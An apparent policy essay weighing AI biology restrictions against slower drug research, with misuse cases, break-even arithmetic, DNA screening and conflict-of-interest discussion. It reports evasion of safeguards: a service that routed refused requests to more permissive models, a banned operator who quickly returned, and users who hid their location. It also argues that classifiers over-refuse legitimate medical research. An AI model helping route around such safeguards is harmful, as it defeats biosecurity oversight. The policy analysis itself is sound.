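| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application for work that could make the virus more dangerous, planned at a military research institute | The project had gone beyond a proposal, because research documents appeared later | Nothing at first, because the classifier blocked the application, but later some editing |
| Bird flu | Thousands of messages over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals | The research group probably had samples of the virus | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, from two weak models |
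| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A grant application on how these viruses evade immunity, focused on weakening one | The same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus | A complete draft in about an hour |
| Venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them, intended for painkillers and antidepressants | The software could also design paralysing compounds | Research help that the classifier mostly allowed |
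| Toxins | Redesign of several toxins for a national research programme, mostly described as medical | The work could produce either medicines or poisons | Research help, and progress reports that the user asked it to keep vague |

Anthropic wrote that the users were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld details partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. The headline could mislead readers who miss the word "possible". In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it isn't available.

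The users had hidden their location, which Anthropic treats as a warning sign. It is a weak one, because a cancer researcher in a country where Claude isn't available would also have to hide their location to use it. Anthropic's own check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states supports this, since most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. The request for vague progress reports is more suspicious, although scientists also keep details vague to protect unpublished work.

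The venom project closely resembles the history of captopril, the blood-pressure drug that Anthropic uses to explain dual-use research. A company looking for a new painkiller might build the same catalogue and software. Anthropic acknowledges that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work, and concludes that only vetting can make it safe to offer help with it. Yet vetting might not have settled this case, because the researcher gave a medical purpose and had state support.

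The cases are also poor evidence of uplift. None of them involved Fable or Mythos. The bird flu researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that the help was limited. It credited its classifiers with keeping the researcher on those weaker models, which is a success for the safeguards if the work was dangerous. In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5 wrote the application. From August, Fable passed its blocked biology questions to Opus 5, so the fallback model could itself do substantial work on a sensitive subject.

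Blocking one company's model may send people to another's. The service behind the chikungunya application sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, and its operator returned within days of being banned. Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies and governments, but it can enforce limits only on its own products.

The five cases can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and cannot count the people it failed to detect. It also doesn't report how many other scientists did similar research with Claude for plainly medical reasons. The company describes the cases as evidence that scientists linked to certain states seek out its models for dual-use work, not as evidence of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse.

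### Trained scientists and drug research

For drug research, the risk from trained scientists matters far more than the risk from beginners, because Anthropic restricted research biology in 2026 mainly out of fear of skilled users. The laboratory trial tested beginners using much older models, so it cannot settle whether those restrictions, including Fable's filter, are justified.

A trained scientist could get more from a model than a beginner does, for the reasons Hong and colleagues give for their result. An expert can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, and already has the manual skills that the participants lacked. Anthropic's testers also found that Mythos 5 was more useful to users with more expertise. But experts have less to learn, and a state programme can hire more of them. The largest uplift may go to people in between, such as a competent biologist moving into an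 unfamiliar speciality. The generalists in the rice exercise were in that position, and so are many scientists at small drug companies.

The restrictions that hinder drug researchers most thus rest on expert ratings, written plans and a few small exercises, which are the weakest kind of evidence. A better test would randomly assign trained scientists to use the restricted model, a public model or no AI on a harmless laboratory project. It would need about 90 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% with reasonable confidence. That would be expensive, but the trial with beginners was more than half that size.

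Such a trial would measure both the medical benefit and the weapons risk, because the harmless project would stand in for both kinds of work. If the restricted model helped trained scientists much more than the public one did, that would strengthen both Anthropic's case for its limits and drug companies' complaints about them. If the two models helped about equally, restricting only the stronger one would do little to hinder medical research or protect the public.

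## Arguments for and against the limits

Even a very good trial of trained scientists would not settle the main question, because someone would still have to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the steady loss from slower medical progress. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the change "a careful bet". A simple calculation shows what odds would justify such a bet.

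### The break-even test

A limit saves lives on balance if the reduction in the yearly probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the deaths the catastrophe would cause, exceeds the lives lost each year to slower medicine. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and slower medicine leads to 20,000 deaths a year, the limit has to cut the yearly risk by more than 20,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to below 0.8%.

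| Deaths in a catastrophe | Lives lost each year to slower medicine | Yearly fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 20 percentage points |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 2 percentage points |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 0.02 percentage points |
| 10 million | 20,000 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 2 percentage points |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 0.02 percentage points |

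Reasonable people could put any of these inputs ten times higher or lower. Ten million deaths is roughly the scale of COVID-19. SecureBio argues that biology needs special care because biological threats copy themselves and favour the attacker, which is a reason to use a high number. But if a chemical attack killed 10,000 people, a limit that led to 20,000 deaths a year would not be worth having even if it prevented one such attack every year.

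The figure of 20,000 is probably too high for a mild limit. If drug researchers lose only the best model and finish 2.4 months later, a drug that prevents 10,000 deaths a year arrives too late for about 2,000 people. Reaching 20,000 would take ten such delayed drugs every year. If the public model refuses to help and the delay is 1.8 years, one such drug each year would be enough to reach 18,000.

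The fall in risk is much harder to estimate. Suppose some group makes a serious attempt at a catastrophe once every ten years on average, and the limit lowers its chance of success from 4% to 2%. The yearly risk then falls by 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 percentage points, and the limit just breaks even. Both the number of attempts and the chance of success are guesses. The studies of beginners and scientists help estimate only the chance of success, and they measured performance on harmless tasks and written plans. Anthropic has placed AI and biological risk "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios", and there is almost no record of such events from which to calculate a rate.

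A company can also apply the test to each part of a limit, since one part may pass while another fails. For example, blocking virology might cut the yearly risk by 0.15 percentage points and cause 2,000 deaths a year, while blocking molecular design might cut the risk by 0.05 points and cause 18,000. With 10 million deaths at stake, the two blocks together would save an average of 20,000 lives a year and lose the same number. Blocking only virology would save a net 13,000 lives a year, while blocking only molecular design would lose a net 13,000.

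These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect a difference like this. OpenAI notes that noncommunicable diseases, including cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes, cause 74% of deaths worldwide. Researchers on those diseases seldom need help with dangerous viruses, but they design molecules and predict toxicity all the time. But a skilled team inventing a weapon might ask about the same things, so nobody can be sure that the molecular design block prevents so little.

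### What the test leaves out

The test counts only deaths, so it gives no value to a pill that clears a patient's psoriasis. It also treats its two sides as independent, although vaccines and antivirals would reduce the deaths in an outbreak. A limit that slows vaccine research could therefore make a catastrophe less likely but deadlier.

The people who gain from faster medicine differ somewhat from those who would suffer in an attack. New drugs mostly help people who are already ill or old, and they reach rich countries first. A pandemic would reach everyone and would probably kill the most people where hospitals are few. Two policies with the same expected number of deaths can therefore differ greatly in fairness.

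Irreversibility is a reason to start with strict limits. A company can lift a limit within days, but it can't take back an answer its model has given or recall a virus that has been released. The deaths of patients who are waiting for treatments are also irreversible, so a strict start makes sense only if the company uses the time to learn something. Anthropic did so between June and August, when it retrained its classifier.

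The test also leaves out consent. A patient who joins a trial of a risky drug first signs a consent form. But nobody has asked the public to accept a higher chance of a man-made pandemic in return for faster cures, or patients to accept slower cures for everyone's safety.

### Patients who cannot wait

Dario Amodei heads the company with the strictest biology filter, but he has a personal reason to take seriously the argument that such limits delay cures. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions that a disease killed Amodei's father only a few years before a cure appeared.

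Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, said that new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. He also said that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. If a drug that prevents 10,000 deaths a year arrived four or five years sooner, it would prevent 40,000 to 50,000 more deaths.

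Predicting a drug's safety involves toxicology, one of the fields that Anthropic still blocked on Fable in August. But most of the years Narasimhan hopes to save must come from trials and regulatory review, because the design stage is too short to account for them. A biology filter has little effect on trials or review. The doubling of the success rate is the part of his forecast that a limit could threaten, but nobody has shown that it depends on a restricted model.

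Patients waiting for a drug, such as a child with muscular dystrophy, are easier to picture than the victims of an attack that may never happen. But while chemists are designing a drug, nobody knows whether it will work, so the people a delay will kill are nearly as hard to identify as the people a pandemic would kill.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, makes the general case against waiting to launch superintelligence. He uses the term to mean AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually do so anyway. Similarly, 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

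His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

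Bostrom then assumes that safety improves during the delay. In most cases the best delay is still no more than a few years. Launching early is better if safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life count for less to them.

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on how many years of life superintelligence is assumed to add. If it added only 20 years to the 40, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Looser access to today's models would add far less than that. If it added one month, the same inequality would give an acceptable risk of about 0.2%, because a month is about 1/480 of 40 years. Someone can therefore accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still support a biology filter.

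Bostrom's advice on timing resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI do. He suggests building the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The companies build the strongest models they can and restrict who may use them for biology while they improve the safeguards. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. This could happen if a company forgot to loosen its limits.

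The argument becomes much stronger if a limit delays powerful AI itself. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If powerful AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, each month of delay means about 2.6 million more deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, a limit that led to a one-month delay would have to cut the risk of a 10-million-death catastrophe by 26 percentage points. A biology filter on a public model does not cause that kind of delay, because the developer keeps training new models and can use them in its own research. Amodei's decision to postpone training by six weeks comes closer to causing one.

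The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's assumptions. Bostrom leaves out future generations, though his own earlier work gave them enormous weight. He also assumes that people care mainly about the length and quality of their lives. Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He concedes that waiting for everyone to agree would amount to a ban.

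Bostrom anticipated part of this. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted for discussion opens by warning that other important factors would affect the best timeline, and that he might never finish his planned analysis of them. A similar caveat in the paper itself infuriates Haggstrom, who thinks it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally.

A worldwide vote on a biology filter would be absurd. Haggstrom's standard is meant for a gamble with everyone's life, while the catastrophe in the break-even test is closer in scale to the risks governments already accept for their citizens when they license laboratories to keep deadly viruses. Citizens consent to those risks indirectly, through laws and regulators. At present, companies make most decisions about these filters, so neither patients nor anyone else has agreed to those decisions, even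 indirectly.

### Rivals and downloadable models

When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June over their hacking ability, the company used the displacement argument in its own defence, replying that other models could find the same software flaws. A critic can make the same argument about biology. The most permissive model in SecureBio's BioTIER test answered nearly all the questions that a model should refuse. Once people can download a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it.

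In the worked example, the limit cut the yearly risk by 0.2 points. If half of the would-be attackers could do equally well with another model, the cut would be 0.1 points, and the limit would be worth keeping only if the medical progress it held back would have saved fewer than 10,000 lives a year.

But drug researchers can switch to other tools too. If the algorithms in AI drug discovery are all open source, as Schrödinger's Ramy Farid told pharmaphorum, a chemist who loses access to Claude can use another tool, and the limit holds back medicine less. If attackers and chemists can switch equally easily, the limit's benefits and harms shrink by the same proportion, so whichever was larger stays larger.

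Attackers and drug companies probably don't switch to another model equally easily. An attacker can use any model that works, but a drug company has to think about where it sends the structures of unpatented compounds, and its lawyers may need months to approve a new supplier. Switching is therefore likely to weaken the protection from a strict limit more than it reduces the harm to research, which is a serious objection to such a limit at a single company. The objection is weaker where the restricted model is far ahead, because an attacker who switches then has to use a much less capable one.

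Such a lead is temporary. A limit that prevents real harm in June may prevent very little by December if a rival has released an equally able model without one, and the company should then loosen it. The delay still has some value because vaccine makers and DNA suppliers can use it to prepare. If every developer assumed that someone else would supply the skill anyway, none would restrict it, and the skill would become available as they had predicted.

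SecureBio wants the US government to replace the companies' separate decisions with one national standard for access. Under this standard, no developer would give unverified users advanced biological abilities by default. SecureBio also wants independent testing of every model that the government buys or deploys, and legal protection for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. Virginia has passed a law to study a voluntary system, in which expert bodies would check models and give a seal of approval to those that pass.

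A national standard would stop an attacker from getting around one American company's limits by going to another. It could not bind developers abroad or recall models that people have already downloaded. It would also make the government's mistakes more harmful. SecureBio reports that in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable, and the company shut the model down worldwide. If officials applied a biology standard that way, they could cut off every laboratory in the country at once.

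### Control at the DNA supplier

Because an attacker also needs physical materials, one could conclude that governments should control those and let people ask a chatbot whatever they like.

The most developed control of this kind is DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies, some of which compare each order with a database of toxin genes and genes from dangerous pathogens before filling it. If part of the order matches, an employee checks whether the matching sequence is hazardous, who the customer is and why they want the DNA. The company then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.

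Screening orders is a much better filter for drug researchers than a safety classifier. Most orders match nothing dangerous, so a cancer laboratory hardly notices the screening. A screener also examines what the customer wants to make, whereas a classifier has to assess a conversation and seems to react strongly to alarming words. Suppliers already need the customer's name, payment and delivery address, which AI companies often lack.

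But screening has gaps. It has depended heavily on the goodwill of suppliers, and a strict rule in one country does not bind suppliers in another. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA, so no supplier sees what they produce. Other dangerous work needs no DNA order. Anthropic inferred that the bird flu researchers it detected already had samples of the virus, and chemical weapons contain no DNA. A respected scientist with a plausible reason will usually pass the customer check, just as they would pass an AI company's vetting.

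AI creates a further gap in the screening of DNA orders, because screening against a database of known sequences may miss a new protein that has the same function as a known one. SecureBio says frontier models are becoming more useful for evading this screening. An unrestricted model could therefore weaken DNA screening, which is supposed to make restrictions on models unnecessary.

Good screening would still reduce the value of the limit on the model. If screening stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whether or not the attacker had a model, the chance of success in the worked example would fall from 4% to 0.4% without the limit and from 2% to 0.2% with it. The limit would then cut the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points and break even at 2,000 lives a year instead of 20,000. It would keep more of its value if models helped attackers get past the screening.

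AI companies should loosen their limits as screening of DNA orders improves, and anyone who wants looser limits has good reason to campaign for better screening. But a company cannot make DNA suppliers in other countries screen their orders, and it has to decide now what its model will answer.

### Who gets through the door

Trusted access is the companies' main answer to the complaint that they are obstructing medicine, but it helps some researchers far more than others. In a start-up with four chemists, one might spend a day a week on security and oversight, which is 5% of the firm's working time. A drug company with 10,000 employees could assign ten people to the same work full time and use 0.1%.

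The rules can be awkward for very small firms such as Mithril Medicine, which Cody Tranbarger ran alone. OpenAI's form for the GPT-Rosalind preview asked, among other things, for a way to report misconduct, but Tranbarger had no one else to report or to report to. He now works at Anthropic, a route to a restricted model that is open to few other founders.

The main obstacle for academics is getting permission to work without the usual filter, not money. Anthropic's *ライフサイエンスチーム向けの Claude*, a product page in Japanese, offers scientists at academic and nonprofit institutions worldwide a plan that is free to start, but a free account with the usual filter is of little use to a virologist. Anthropic at first gave that permission only to a set of US organisations, and OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only US universities.

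The loss to medicine could be largest where access is hardest to get. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries, and RefusalBench classed a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium as borderline. If a new vaccine would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 2.4-month delay would mean about 20,000 more deaths, as many as the yearly loss in the break-even example. Laboratories in countries with high rates of tuberculosis may know the disease best but be the least likely to pass an American company's checks.

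The companies fairly reply that an unfamiliar laboratory in a country with poor business records is harder to verify than a nearby university. If a company admitted everyone who worked on an important disease, it would soon have no meaningful vetting.

There are reasons for strict checks, but AI companies don't have to make every small laboratory meet them alone. A university, a national health institute or an international research funder could run a secure workspace for many laboratories, check their staff and take responsibility for them. A laboratory without a sponsor could send its questions to a vetted partner. Both arrangements would be slower than direct access but better than a refusal.

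SecureBio's national standard might make the rules clearer and replace what SecureBio describes as a patchwork of rules set by individual companies. It would not necessarily make access fairer between countries. Anthropic already had to coordinate with the US government before it could admit organisations abroad, and a US standard would give the government more say over which foreign laboratories get access.

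### Anthropic as a drug developer

Anthropic's partial answer to the problem of neglected diseases is to work on them itself. This raises another objection, because a company that develops drugs with its best model has a commercial interest when it decides which drug researchers may use that model.

Anthropic quickly became a drug developer. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that builds tools for drug development, for a reported $400 million in stock. In May, SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reported that the company aimed to make research and development in the life sciences ten times as fast and had opened laboratories for basic research. In June, Anthropic launched Fable with most of biology blocked and said it would run early-stage drug programmes. Ellis-Taitt dates its purchase of Tranbarger's company to July.

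Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed in September that the company has a laboratory, which is in the San Francisco Bay Area. He told Reuters that Anthropic does some experiments there and some with outside partners, as most biotechnology companies do. According to Ya Libnan, a spokesperson later said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery and declined to explain further. A person familiar with the work said Anthropic wants Claude to direct laboratory robots with little human help. The spokesperson said human oversight remained essential for safety.

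The drug programmes are a separate effort. In October, Anthropic announced that they included treatments for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, which Tranbarger had brought with him. 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！* that Tranbarger also plans several new projects, and that human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest. If the trials took the average time, the first drug would reach patients in about 2036.

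Anthropic gives several reasons for working on drugs itself. It says it wants to treat diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and Kauderer-Abrams calls the life sciences by far the biggest opportunity for AI to benefit the world. Anthropic also expects to improve Claude by learning what slows real projects down. Udinmwen quotes the company as saying that the best way to find these bottlenecks is "to get deeply involved in real drug programs". Kauderer-Abrams added that Anthropic could do some experiments much faster in its own laboratory.

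These reasons are plausible, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Drugs for rare diseases can be very profitable, since some sell for millions of dollars per patient. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warned that drugmakers might fear a technology company moving into their business, but added that it was far too early for sweeping conclusions. Two people familiar with Anthropic's work told Reuters that the company has a trust problem with customers, who may worry about what it will learn from them. Applying for access makes this worse, because a drug company has to describe its research to a possible competitor.

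Anthropic's own scientists have also had a head start. The company's protein designers were using Mythos 5 when it launched, at least three months before the first outside life scientists entered the verification programme. Some head start is unavoidable, because somebody has to test a model before others can use it, but every month of the limit makes it longer.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic has set or kept a limit to help its own drugs. It introduced its first biology filter in May 2025, almost a year before it bought a biotechnology company. It introduced a much broader filter in June 2026, two months after the purchase, which looks worse, but it applied similar restrictions to cybersecurity, where it had no drug to protect. It also published the faster protein-design code that its internal model had written, and helped companies that might one day compete with it, such as Generate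 Biomedicines.

The limits also cost Anthropic money. Ellis-Taitt points out that the company announced its drug programmes a day after filing to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange, and that the filing listed the discovery of cures first among the benefits of AI. A company that tells investors this wants drug researchers as customers. It would make little sense to turn away paying drug companies in 2026 to protect medicines that could not reach the market for another ten years.

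Anthropic would be self-dealing if, for example, it rejected or delayed applicants who work on the same diseases as its own team, kept a limit after its safety staff thought it unnecessary, or passed information from applications to its drug designers. Outsiders could not currently detect any of this, because the company has not said how many applicants it accepts or why it rejects the others. It could publish this information, keep its drug team away from the vetting, let an outside body hear appeals, and hold its own scientists to the same rules as approved customers.

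Google's ban on commercial use of AlphaFold 3 is a clearer example of a commercial limit, and Google was open about its motive. A safety limit is harder to judge because a company can sincerely believe in it and still benefit from it.

Other AI developers are also moving into drug development. Ellis-Taitt reports that OpenAI has bought a platform for coordinating drug programmes, and that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a leading AI company to buy an entire drug company in 2027. The buyer would then have drugs already on the market to protect when deciding whether its direct competitors could use its best model.
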